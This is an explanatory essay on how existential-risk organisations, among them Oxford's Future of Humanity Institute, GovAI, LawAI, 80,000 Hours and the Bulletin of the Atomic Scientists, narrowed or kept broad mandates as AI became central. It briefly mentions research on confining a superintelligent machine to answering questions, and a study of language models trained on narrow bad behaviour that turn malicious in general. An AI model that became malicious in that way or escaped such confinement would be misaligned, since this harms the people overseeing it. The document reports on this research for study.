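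By 2011 the institute's most-cited article was a paper by Bostrom and Sandberg on cognitive enhancement, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, an online chronology begun by Issa Rice. But the staff were already leaving the subject. Sandberg writes that by about 2010 they still saw plenty of interest in enhancement, but expected it to matter less over the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. Few academic groups give up their most-cited subject, so this choice is fairly good evidence that the staff acted on their own view of what mattered.

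AI had been a background topic at the institute for years, and was one of several subjects at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke. It became central while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, because the problem of controlling a superintelligent system, especially one that could improve itself, turned out to be much larger than he had expected. A study group discussed his drafts and wrote research papers on the questions they raised.

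The January 2011 conference that Sandberg takes as the start of the turn was the institute's first devoted explicitly to AI. Guests received an early manuscript of the book, and Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke there. Stuart Armstrong joined that September and Daniel Dewey in 2012, both to work on technical AI safety, years before the first large grants for it. In one early paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom asked whether people could safely use a very intelligent machine if they kept it isolated and only let it answer questions.

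### Hiring changed more slowly than the agenda

Timelines Wiki lists 17 researchers who joined the institute between 2006 and 2016. Judging by the field it gives for each, or by their known work where it gives none, the mix of fields among them changed more slowly than the story of the book suggests.

| Years | Researchers listed | AI safety | Main subjects of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2010 | 5 | 0 | Enhancement, ethics, decisions under uncertainty, cognitive science |
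| 2011 to 2013 | 5 | 2 | Effects of new technology, long-term priorities |
| 2015 to 2016 | 7 | 1 | Effective altruism, population ethics, decision theory, insurance risk, biosecurity |

Only three of the twelve people listed as joining after 2010 came to work on AI safety, or four counting Vincent Müller, who came to study future technology and ran AI conferences. The list omits the AI safety researcher Jan Leike and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who joined in 2011 and later wrote an influential report on AI. The true AI share was probably higher, but the institute was clearly still hiring philosophers and risk specialists after its turn to AI.

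A record of hires also does not show who changed subject after arriving, as Bostrom did. Most contracts lasted two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that the institute offered an extension to about 30 percent of the people it hired. With that much turnover, the institute could change its agenda within a few years without dismissing anyone.

### The governance team

The largest addition came in 2017, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined to set up the Governance of AI Program. The staff had concluded that solving the technical problem of AI safety might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to choose to build and use safe systems. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modeled how competition could discourage that choice. If the first developer to finish wins everything, each has a motive to cut back on safety to finish sooner.

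In 2018 the program published a research agenda and Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI capabilities. It later proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share any extraordinary profits widely. It grew into the institute's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg attributes the departure to the restrictions the Faculty of Philosophy placed on the program.

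GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, up from about 30 a year earlier. That is roughly the size of the whole Oxford institute at its peak. The research team grew from 11 to 17, and the rest of the growth came in areas such as training and operations. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships that year. GovAI, whose team was once the largest part of the institute, also moved its main office from Oxford to London.

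GovAI's start date depends on what one counts, so a chart of new AI organizations could reasonably place it in any of three years. Its director writes that it began ten years ago, while Sandberg dates the program to 2017. GovAI left the university in 2021, but according to the annual report, 2025 was its first full year as an independent organization. Another nonprofit presumably housed it in between.

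Some GovAI staff used to work on a wider range of risks. John Halstead, for example, co-wrote a 2017 report on existential risk for the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between the institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its recommendations were to set rules for geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), plan for severe pandemics, and build international support for reducing existential risk. Halstead now leads GovAI's threat modeling team, which estimates how much harm people could do with AI, including through biological and chemical attacks. He still works on several kinds of catastrophe, but GovAI approaches all of them through AI.

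### What stayed broad

The Oxford institute peaked at about 40 staff just before the COVID-19 pandemic. Its biosafety team had taken part in United Nations talks on biological weapons and studied how to trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. When the pandemic began, other researchers set up a forecasting project that advised several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Brauner and colleagues studied which government measures slowed the virus, and according to Sandberg, their paper became one of the ten most cited in the history of the journal *Science*.

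The institute's macrostrategy research included how much a spacefaring civilization could achieve and why nobody has found signs of alien life. From 2018, a training program gave young researchers two years to explore subjects like these, because the institute found that most of its job applicants had too narrow a focus. The institute also funded doctoral students in fields from law to zoology.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, covers asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as well as AI, but its best-known estimates put the risk from AI far above the others. Sandberg treats the book as the culmination of all the institute's research on existential risk. That broad research thus produced one of the strongest arguments for concentrating on AI.

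Nobody seems to have published the institute's staff numbers by subject. AI governance was the largest team, and a separate group worked on technical safety. AI was therefore probably the largest subject at the peak, but it may not have accounted for most of the staff.

The Oxford center's public mission statements did not reflect its shift toward AI. Sandberg collected the versions that appeared on its website between 2005 and 2020. In them, the center promised to study "big picture questions for humanity" or to help bring about "a long flourishing future", and none mentions AI. A broad mission statement is therefore weak evidence that a center's work is broad, which matters for judging Cambridge.

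### Starting a subject and handing it on

According to Sandberg, the Oxford staff regularly looked for an important subject that others had overlooked, showed that research on it could make progress, and attracted people to it. Once the subject was well established, they let it go and moved on to the next one. Research on which jobs machines might take over, for instance, continued in another program at the Oxford Martin School.

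The institute was still working on AI when it closed, thirteen years after the conference that began the turn, partly because AI was never one subject. The staff handed on parts of it but kept finding new questions. Surveys of when experts expect human-level AI grew into AI Impacts, a separate project. Governance research became GovAI. Technical safety research spread as people left for AI companies. Leike, for example, helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, and later led OpenAI's alignment team before joining Anthropic. In its last years the institute opened a program on digital minds to study whether AI systems could be sentient and what people would owe them if they were.

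In 2011 there were also few other people who could take on AI safety work. Many AI researchers doubted that AI safety was a science at all, and the institute's staff began publishing at AI conferences partly to persuade them. By 2021 the largest AI companies had their own safety teams, so this explanation was much weaker.

A third explanation is that the staff thought AI might determine everything else about the future. They chose subjects by importance and by how much difference their own work would make. While AI was neglected, both were reasons to work on it. Once other people took it up, AI was still important, but it was less clear how much difference the institute's work would make. Donors' interest and the expertise the institute had built would also have made it harder to leave the field.

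Sandberg's account may make the practice look more deliberate than it was. He wrote it in 2024, when he could already see which subjects had flourished elsewhere. The insurance research moved because it had never fitted the institute well, and the governance team left to escape university rules. The institute never handed on existential risk in general, which remained a core subject throughout.

### The hiring freeze

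From late 2020 the staff had much less control over the agenda. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the university stopped the institute from hiring, with occasional exceptions that the institute had to negotiate. By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. The institute usually could not replace people who left, so the mix of subjects in those years reflects who stayed more than what Bostrom or his colleagues wanted to study.

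The conflict with the university also held back work unrelated to AI. Jan Kulveit, who led the pandemic forecasting project, wanted to expand it worldwide and warn of a second wave. A donor offered to pay, but the expansion never happened because the university could not easily accept a grant that would be used to hire outside software engineers.

Former staff told Ough that the Faculty of Philosophy was trying to throttle the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the institute's former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the training program, resigned in 2021 with a letter that criticized Bostrom for delegating poorly and neglecting relations with the university. In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom for several months while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996 and his apology for it. The university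 concluded that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere.

According to Bostrom, the university said it closed the institute in 2024 because it lacked the capacity to manage it. Ough's essay relies heavily on former staff, the faculty chair declined to comment, and the magazine that published the essay receives money from Coefficient Giving, once the institute's biggest donor. But neither side's account suggests that the university closed the institute because of its work on AI. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future but in a more conventional academic style, survived in the same faculty.

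### Cambridge's agenda since 2012

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the donor Jaan Tallinn founded the Cambridge center in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh came from Oxford to help set it up. The center's remit covered extreme risks from new technology and human activity in general, but AI was prominent from the start. The university announced the center under the headline "Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future". The headline refers to the mathematician I. J. Good's claim that a machine more intelligent than people would be the last thing anyone needed to invent.

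No public count of the center's staff by subject appears to exist for any year, so its agenda has to be judged from its projects.

| Period | Work on AI | Work on other risks |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2016 | Helped organize the Puerto Rico conference; launched a separate AI center | Workshop with the Vatican on the environment; a general conference on catastrophic risk |
| 2017 to 2018 | Meetings on decision theory and AI safety; reports on the misuse of AI and on AI races | Biological weapons treaty; new developments in bioengineering; farming and geoengineering |
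| 2019 to 2020 | Advice to a United Nations panel on digital technology | The TERRA bibliography; a report on sustainability in business school rankings |
| 2023 to 2026 | Research on military AI | *The Era of Global Risk*, with chapters on volcanoes, ecosystems and biosecurity; a general master's program |

The center did substantial work on AI in each period but appears never to have dropped its other subjects. In 2017, for instance, it asked about 30 European and American experts which developments in biological engineering deserved attention, and took their list of 20 to a meeting of the countries that have signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It also held more than 30 workshops on subjects including nuclear security, cybersecurity and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population.

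These projects show which subjects the center worked on better than they show how it divided its effort among them. Most are known from the center's own announcements, and two people could have run the biology projects while ten worked on AI. Some papers credited to the center, such as a 2017 study of waterbird conservation, are only loosely connected to catastrophe and may reflect the interests of affiliated biologists elsewhere in Cambridge.

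The two institutes also worked together on some projects. Both took part in the 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, and Timelines Wiki lists a 2016 biotechnology workshop that they hosted together. Counting joint projects once for each institute would overstate the field's activity in both AI and biology.

The evidence still suggests that Cambridge stayed broad. The center continues to work on subjects unrelated to AI. This is better evidence than its current remit, which names no single hazard, as the Institute for Technology and Humanity describes it, because the Oxford institute's mission was equally general. The center's MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, a one-year master's degree, also commits it to teaching about risk in general. Finding out whether AI's share of its staff rose after 2022 would require checking archived copies of its staff pages.

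### Why the two may have diverged

The clearest difference is that Cambridge gave AI its own institution early. In 2016 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, provided £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which grew out of the existential risk center. Price left to lead it. Sandberg also lists it among the Oxford institute's projects because Oxford was a partner, but it was based in Cambridge. Cambridge researchers and donors interested mainly in AI could now join or fund the new center instead of the existential risk center. At Oxford the AI teams stayed inside the institute until 2021, and by the time the largest one left, the hiring freeze prevented the institute from rebuilding around other risks.

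The separate center studied more than catastrophe. The Institute for Technology and Humanity describes its work as ranging from discrimination by algorithms to consciousness and democracy. A third center, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, studies how to combine human and machine intelligence. Much of this work probably never took time from researchers who studied volcanoes or pandemics.

Leadership also differed. Bostrom directed the Oxford institute for all of its nineteen years and wrote the book that turned it toward AI. He gave his colleagues a lot of freedom, but the people he attracted tended to share his interests. Cambridge's founders came from different fields, and the one who moved most fully into AI did so by taking charge of another center. Rees and the economist Partha Dasgupta organized workshops with the Vatican, one of which influenced the Pope's 2015 letter on climate change.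 A center whose senior figures have such varied contacts has more reasons to keep working on several subjects.

The effect of funding is harder to judge because the Cambridge center has not published as full a history of its income as the Oxford center has. At Oxford, the later grants let staff start their own groups, the largest of which worked on AI. At Cambridge, the big restricted grant for AI paid for a new center, so the old one did not have to change course. Restricted money can therefore protect a broad agenda if it funds a separate center, and flexible money can speed up a shift that staff already want.

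Teaching probably explains less. Researchers at the Oxford institute had no duty to teach, which made it easy for them to change subjects. A degree in global risk needs people who can teach about more than one hazard, and enrolled students expect the course to continue. But the Cambridge degree is too recent to explain why the center was broad in 2018, though it may help keep it broad from now on.

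The careers of the Oxford institute's senior staff suggest that people mattered at least as much as institutional design in the shift toward AI. According to Ough, Ord now works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, Drexler works on AI governance and strategy, and Armstrong works at a company trying to build safe AI. Only Sandberg, who is finishing a book on what advanced civilizations could achieve, has kept mainly to other questions. Ord, Drexler and Armstrong still chose to work on AI when the institute's agenda and grants no longer bound them.

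## Organizations that dropped a broad mandate for AI after 2022

Ord, Drexler and Armstrong moved to AI individually. Since 2022, whole organizations in the same circle have done so too. One changed its name, another stopped most of its new work on other causes, and others opened an AI unit or changed whom they invited to apply. Opening an AI unit can leave existing work on other risks intact, while changing an organization's name may mean that work ends.

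### A new name

Researchers at Harvard founded the Legal Priorities Project to find out which areas of legal research would do the most good. EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* gives the founding year as 2020 and describes the project's aims as reducing existential risk and helping future generations flourish. Its researchers studied problems ranging from pandemic preparedness to the design of institutions.

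The project is now the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and works only on AI. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* explains that the team came to see AI as the most important legal challenge of the time and found little rigorous legal research on it. These reasons again match the tests of importance and neglectedness. The change came after 2 May 2023, when the group was still publishing under its old name, about five months after ChatGPT's release. The team may have formed its view of AI earlier.

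LawAI now has one team on American law and policy, one on the European Union's AI Act, and one on longer-range ideas such as AI systems that follow the law. Its purpose arguably widened even though its subject narrowed, because its stated mission is now to promote security, welfare and the rule of law, with no mention of existential risk or future generations. Someone who thought AI could never cause a catastrophe might still want the AI Act enforced well, so not all of LawAI's work belongs in a count of existential-risk research.

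### New units and new calls for applicants

By early 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research group that also works on animal welfare and global health, was setting up an AI policy think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A unit like this immediately raises AI's share of an organization's work, but other work shrinks only if the unit takes its staff or money. The risk to the parent organization comes later, if the unit grows faster than the rest of it. The clearest example is GovAI, which became the Oxford institute's largest team and continued after the institute closed.

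The ERA fellowship in Cambridge once supported young researchers working on several existential risks. By 2025, when Open Philanthropy funded its AI fellowships, it had changed its call for applicants and moved to AI. This kind of narrowing is easy to miss because nobody loses a job. Its effects appear years later, when a center looking for a nuclear or climate specialist finds fewer candidates.

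Despite its broad name, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists only AI research among its projects for 2025. It is a poor example of a change after ChatGPT, though, because it was already publishing on conflict between AI systems by 2020. The center tries to prevent "s-risks", futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale. One team studies how a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior can turn malicious in general. Another wants AI systems to bargain using "safe Pareto improvements", arrangements that leave all sides at least as well off as they would otherwise be, so that a breakdown between powerful systems does less harm. The center also studies when such interventions are safe to try. It cut back its community building in 2025 after several staff left.

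### What 80,000 Hours changed

80,000 Hours is a career advice organization, not a research center, but it influences who applies to the research centers. It reports that in a 2024 survey of effective altruists, it was again one of the main influences on people who joined the movement. Its headcount grew by 53 percent between 2022 and 2024, so a shrinking staff does not explain why it narrowed its focus to AI.

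80,000 Hours announced its shift toward AI on 20 March 2025 in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2025). The organization had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its website and podcast still covered many others. It now planned "little to no investigation" of careers in areas unrelated to AI. Its main reasons were that AGI might come soon and that few people were working on the risks. It also said it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well alongside everything else. In April, chief executive Niel Bowerman explained what the shift meant for each program.

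| Program | Before | Plan in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast | About 40% of main episodes on AI over two years | About 80% |
| New articles | Many causes | Topics relevant to making AGI go well |
| Old articles | Online and promoted | Online, but less prominent |
| Career guide | First stop for new visitors | The same, perhaps with AI introduced earlier |
| Individual advice | Already favored people interested in AI | Little change, with a higher bar for others |
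| Job board | Jobs in many causes | Fewer jobs outside AI, with more automated selection in global health, climate and animal welfare |
| Headhunting | Mostly AI | The same |

The podcast lost the most breadth. Luisa Rodriguez, one of its hosts, wrote that about 12 of the 38 main episodes in 2024 were about AI, which leaves about 26 on other subjects. If 80 percent of 38 episodes a year were about AI, only about eight would cover other subjects. Keeping 26 at that share would require 130 episodes a year. The podcast planned to hire another host, but no plausible expansion could increase its output that much.

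The rule for new articles allows some topics beyond AI itself, because staff ask how much a piece would help AI go well rather than how closely it relates to AI. Biosecurity qualifies where AI increases the danger. Staff also considered exceptions for important updates on other topics, such as mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). An article on nuclear command and AI could also qualify, but one on growing food after a volcanic eruption probably would not.

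80,000 Hours also kept a book deal for its career guide. Its *Half-year update* (2026) announced a new edition for late May 2026 with two more chapters on AI, one about jobs and one arguing that AI is the most pressing issue. The organization had 50 staff by February 2026.

### The objections and the replies

Many commenters on the announcement agreed that AI was the top priority but still thought the decision was wrong. One who posts as Rockwell wanted 80,000 Hours to launch a separate AI organization and keep the original, because smaller groups could not quickly replace thirteen years of reputation and search traffic. Noah Birnbaum, who organized an effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, expected the group to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. Another commenter cited a survey in which about 30 percent of effective altruists said they would not have joined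 a movement that ignored their main cause.

The staff accepted much of this. Arden Koehler, who ran the website, agreed that the audience might shrink, though she hoped a more urgent message would attract others, such as older people. Cody Fenwick said they had considered a second website and might still build one, but were limited by staff time. There was also no separate team working on other causes that could leave and form its own organization.

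80,000 Hours' total audience has not shrunk so far. By its September 2025 review, people had spent more than twice as many hours on its content that year as in all of 2024, mostly because of a new video program. This doesn't settle Birnbaum's worry, since a larger audience for AI videos would not help a student who wants to work on nuclear treaties.

Others defended the change as more honest. Neel Nanda argued that if 80,000 Hours already had strong views about where its advice should lead, it was better to say so than to look open-minded. This is a good reply to people who wanted to keep the old appearance, but it doesn't answer those who wanted the advice itself to stay open. A commenter named Jason described the choice as between counseling, which starts from the client's values, and recruiting, which starts from the organization's goals. He noted that 80,000 Hours had never been purely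 a counselor but was moving toward recruiting.

Koehler also responded to the criticism that 80,000 Hours now treated the question of how to do the most good as settled. She argued that people and organizations have always needed an intermediate goal.

Critics also complained about how few people had a say. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, found it odd that the staff of one organization could decide something likely to change the whole movement. Chana Messinger, a staff member, had written earlier in the discussion that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the shift for more than a year. This suggests that the decision was not hasty, but it doesn't show that outsiders had much influence on it. A private organization does not need its readers' permission, and Jason pointed out that other groups can offer career advice too. But he also wanted more lead time. A few months' public notice would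 probably have done 80,000 Hours little harm while giving those groups a chance to expand.

The dispute over timing centered on a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, which the announcement cited as support for AGI by 2030. David Mathers objected that a system could meet the question's criteria by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a model car and imitating a person. Doing these things would not show that it could do a job lasting weeks. Bowerman conceded that the question was a "mediocre proxy" and said he had included it to show how far forecasts had moved. Internally, 80,000 Hours mostly used a definition from Google DeepMind, under which AGI performs at least as well as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

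Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' credibility if AI leveled off. Koehler answered that its reputation might suffer, but that the leveling off would probably be good news for the world. Another commenter suggested that 80,000 Hours commit to returning to a broad approach if investment in AI fell below a set amount or AI systems missed a set benchmark by 2030. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours had promised to look for signs that the strategy was failing, but it set no such thresholds. It has since moved its best guess for when AGI will arrive slightly later, but it has not returned to a broad approach, and in July 2026 it narrowed its job board further.

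Rockwell's strongest argument is that if transformative AI is five years away, experts on nuclear war and pandemics need to do their best work in those five years, whatever they think of AI. Fenwick said he mostly agreed, and that the new strategy includes work on these dangers where it affects how the arrival of AI goes. This leaves nuclear and biological risk partly within the organization's remit and most other risks outside it.

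Geoffrey Miller wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign against building AGI rather than broaden its focus. He thought it should stop helping people toward AGI at all, and he argued that its past advice to join AI companies had made those companies more respectable but no safer. Koehler replied that she and others at 80,000 Hours were much less pessimistic than Miller, though she counted research on how a pause could work as part of the new focus.

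One supporter, calebp, offered a practical explanation for the shift in the comments. He thought that 80,000 Hours staff had increasingly wanted to focus on AI, and that outsiders underestimate how hard it is to run an organization whose stated mission doesn't match what its employees care about. If the mission had stayed the same, he suggested, senior people might have left, which would have changed the organization's character. Staff at a broad-mandate research center could put similar pressure on its director, even if no donor asked for a change.

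### Groups that stayed broad

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and conferences, chose not to specialize in AI. Oscar Howie, its chief of staff, responded to the announcement by reaffirming the center's "principles-first" approach, which teaches people how to compare causes without giving them a fixed answer, although he also called reducing AI risk critically important.

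The center kept its broad mandate but did not take over the work that 80,000 Hours gave up. Zachary Robinson, the center's chief executive, said he wanted a job board and career advice for all causes to exist, but that building them would be a major undertaking and the center lacked the staff. He hoped that Probably Good, a smaller career adviser, would do much of the work.

Some policy and research groups also kept a general remit. Global Shield presses governments to prepare for catastrophes of every kind, although Open Philanthropy classified its 2025 grant to the group under AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, focuses on AI, biosecurity and how governments manage extreme risks. Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has studied nuclear war and asteroids as well as AI. These groups show that an organization can take AI seriously without dropping other subjects.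 However, a general remit is weak evidence of how staff divide their time, as the Oxford institute's mission statements showed.

### Looking for work on other risks in 2026

80,000 Hours stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change on its job board in July 2026. *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) says that AI had improved faster than expected, so work on it now promised far more impact than work in those fields. The board still lists junior jobs in the three fields and links to other job boards.

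The July cuts did not include nuclear security. In 2025 Conor Barnes, who worked on the board, had counted it and biosecurity as relevant if AGI comes soon. Work on feeding people after a global disaster appears in neither announcement. ALLFED and a few other groups do most of that work, so applicants would do better to approach them directly.

Other routes into the field still cover several risks, including Cambridge's master's degree in global risk and the University of Chicago's fellowship on existential risk. Probably Good gives general career advice, and the Centre for Effective Altruism runs an opportunity board. By comparison, someone interested in AI can apply to GovAI, ERA, MATS or LawAI's seasonal fellowships, and may also hear from an 80,000 Hours headhunter.

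How much this harms research on other risks probably depends on the size of each field. Climate research has universities, government agencies and its own job markets, so it can find recruits outside effective altruism. The study of food supplies after a nuclear winter has so few specialists that losing two or three recruits a year could noticeably slow it.

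## Public messaging, from the Doomsday Clock to open letters on AI

Whereas 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists started with nuclear weapons and added other dangers over the decades, with AI among the latest. The Future of Life Institute also has a broad remit, but it is best known for its open letters about AI. Public statements are poor evidence of how an organization spends its money, but they do influence which dangers voters and officials hear about.

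### How the Clock works

The Doomsday Clock dates from 1947, when the newsletter that Manhattan Project scientists had started two years earlier became a magazine. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2017 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2017), the editors wanted a cover image that looked serious and urgent. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to one of the physicists, drew the last quarter of a clock face and set the hands at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good to her.

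The position of the clock's hands first became meaningful in 1949, when the editors moved them to three minutes to midnight after the first Soviet nuclear test. They moved the hands to two minutes in response to the hydrogen bomb and left them there until 1960, according to Salon (2023). In 1991, as the Cold War ended, the editors moved them back to 17 minutes, the farthest they have been from midnight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has reset the clock 27 times, according to its *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

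For a quarter of a century, the Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, alone decided where to set the hands of the Doomsday Clock. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear threats?* (2023), the Bulletin's board of directors took over after his death in 1973 and gave the task to a Science and Security Board of experts in 2008. That board consults the Board of Sponsors, which had 18 Nobel laureates in 2007 and has eight now.

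The experts discuss recent events and existing trends and then agree on a time, without using a formula. The Bulletin says in its answers to common questions, which Transcend reposted, that the Clock is "not a forecasting tool". Nobody can therefore convert eighty-five seconds into a probability like Ord's one in six.

The board sets the Doomsday Clock without a formula, so a lot depends on who its members are. The chair, Daniel Holz, is a physicist who also directs the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. The biographies in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025) list at least six specialists in nuclear weapons or arms control, along with experts on climate, energy and public health. Herb Lin, who studies cyber policy, and Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force general who writes about military technology, work in fields close to AI.

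### More dangers, with nuclear war still first

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists covered climate change decades before factoring it into the Doomsday Clock. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, wrote in a Kroc Institute essay (2023) that contributors were worried about the atmosphere by the early 1960s and that a 1978 cover story said people were warming the Earth. The directors first considered climate change in setting the Clock in January 2007, when they moved the hands from seven minutes to midnight to five. The Bulletin's *5 minutes to midnight* (2007) calls the danger from climate change "nearly as dire" as that from nuclear weapons, but all ten of its closing recommendations deal with nuclear weapons, materials or power.

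| Statement | Setting | Dangers, in the order given | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5 minutes | Nuclear weapons, climate change | None |
| 2015 | 3 minutes | Climate change, nuclear arsenals | Not among the main reasons |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Nuclear war, climate change, biological threats, disruptive technology | Not among the main reasons |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Nuclear war, climate change, biological threats, disruptive technology, disinformation | Four of the seven paragraphs in the detailed part on technology, which comes last |
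| 2026 | 85 seconds | Nuclear war, climate change, biological threats, AI, autocracy | One of the seven paragraphs on the first four dangers; two of the four recommendations |

The two dates that divide the history of the other centers had little immediate effect on the Clock. In January 2015, when *Superintelligence* was already a bestseller and the Puerto Rico conference on AI was taking place, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the hands from five minutes to midnight to three. The National Catholic Reporter quotes its reasons as "unchecked climate change" and the size and modernization of nuclear arsenals. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, the hands went from 100 seconds to 90. The Bulletin's *A time of unprecedented danger* (2023) attributes the change "largely (though not exclusively)" to the war in Ukraine. The Bulletin also mentioned technology, but Common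 Dreams summarizes that concern as the spread of disinformation.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gave AI serious attention a year later, but was skeptical. Its *A moment of historic danger* (2024) reports that some respected experts feared for humanity's survival, while others found this speculative and a distraction from present harms. It also argues that AI can hurt people physically only if someone connects it to a device or acts on its output. If somebody wired ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button, humanity would be in danger, but the danger "would be from nuclear weapons, not AI". The 2025 statement calls the idea that AI is an existential threat on its own "highly speculative", but predicts that the danger will grow with each generation of models.

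The 2026 text drops that phrase. In its opening paragraph, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists now lists the "potential threat of artificial intelligence" with nuclear war, climate change and "other apocalyptic dangers". The tone has changed slightly, but the specific worries are the same as before: new pathogens designed with AI's help, AI in military command, and AI-generated falsehoods that make the other threats harder to deal with. In Ord's terms, the Bulletin still treats AI mainly as a risk factor.

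The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still puts nuclear war first. Its 2026 statement begins with three conflicts that involved nuclear-armed states, a growing arms race, and the coming expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. In the detailed section on nuclear risk, the Bulletin asks both countries to keep to the treaty's limits, exchange data and begin new talks. It mentions AI there only in a list of things that great powers compete over. The Bulletin needs no extra funding to name nuclear war first, whereas research on the subject needs donors.

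Some news headlines about the 2026 Doomsday Clock setting gave AI more prominence than the press release did. The release, reposted by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP (2026), lists "disruptive technologies like artificial intelligence" second, ahead of biology and climate. The headline of PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight amid threats from AI* (2026) lists AI first and nuclear war last. The headline of Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) mentions unregulated AI and "mirror life" but not nuclear weapons. Someone who read only the headlines could easily think that AI had become the Clock's main concern, and a study that counted headlines would find a much stronger shift toward AI than the release itself shows.

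Judging by its public description, the organization has not reorganized around AI either. It lists nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies as its three areas of work, and the last includes both AI and biotechnology. Alexandra Bell, who succeeded Bronson as president in 2025, had worked on nuclear arms control at the US State Department, which also suggests that the organization was not trying to make AI its main focus.

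### Can one clock measure unlike dangers?

Bronson calls including climate change one of the Bulletin's most controversial decisions. A nuclear exchange could destroy a civilization within minutes, but climate change does its damage over decades, so it is hard to say what would count as midnight. *Unwind the Doomsday Clock?*, an online discussion of a magazine critique, quotes the climate physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert, who suggests that warming might count as a doomsday if it made the world uninhabitable for about half of humanity. He adds that the world is nowhere near that path, but that some risk remains while there is fossil fuel left to burn. Midnight is even harder to define for AI, because experts disagree about whether AI could cause a doomsday at all.

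Bronson defends the Clock as answering a simple question, whether people are in more danger than they used to be. For decades, she argues, looking at nuclear weapons was enough to answer it, but by the early twenty-first century climate change was too serious to leave out. Both dangers also require governments to cooperate, so it makes sense to warn about them together.

This is a good argument for watching several dangers, but a weaker one for combining them into a single number. If the Clock is meant to compare the present with the past, its list of dangers should stay the same, and it hasn't. The 1991 setting of 17 minutes to midnight did not account for global warming, though the magazine had told its readers about it thirteen years earlier. Part of the move from 17 minutes to 85 seconds may come from the change in which dangers the Clock counts.

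The Clock's single setting also can't show good and bad news separately. In 2015 governments reached the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement, but in January 2016 the board kept the hands at three minutes because it judged that the nuclear situation remained dangerous, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is still three minutes to midnight*. People who saw only the Clock learned nothing about either agreement. Some experts also think the Clock exaggerates the danger. Borenstein (2015), in *Atomic Scientists*, reported that others in the field found the 2015 setting far too gloomy.

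The Doomsday Clock's format makes it harder for an organization with a broad mandate to neglect one of its risks, because every January the board has to justify the setting by going through all the dangers on its list. Readers would notice if it skipped nuclear war in favor of AI. A center that publishes whatever its researchers finish has no such check.

### Letters with a single subject

Open letters usually cover one subject because thousands of signers have to agree to the same text. Four letters on AI became well known. The Future of Life Institute organized three, and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works only on AI, organized the fourth, the statement of May 2023.

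| Date | What the text asks for | Some of the signatories | Other catastrophes in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on making AI "robust and beneficial" | Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell | None |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak | Only technologies that society had already restricted |
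| May 2023 | That the world treat AI extinction risk as a priority | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis | Pandemics and nuclear war |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry | None |

The 2015 letter is much milder than its reputation. It says AI could bring enormous benefits, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty, and recommends research on how to avoid "potential pitfalls". The word "extinction" doesn't appear. Thousands of people signed, including many AI researchers who would not have signed a prediction of catastrophe. But Hawking and Musk had each warned in late 2014 that AI could threaten humanity, and many news reports interpreted the letter in light of those warnings.

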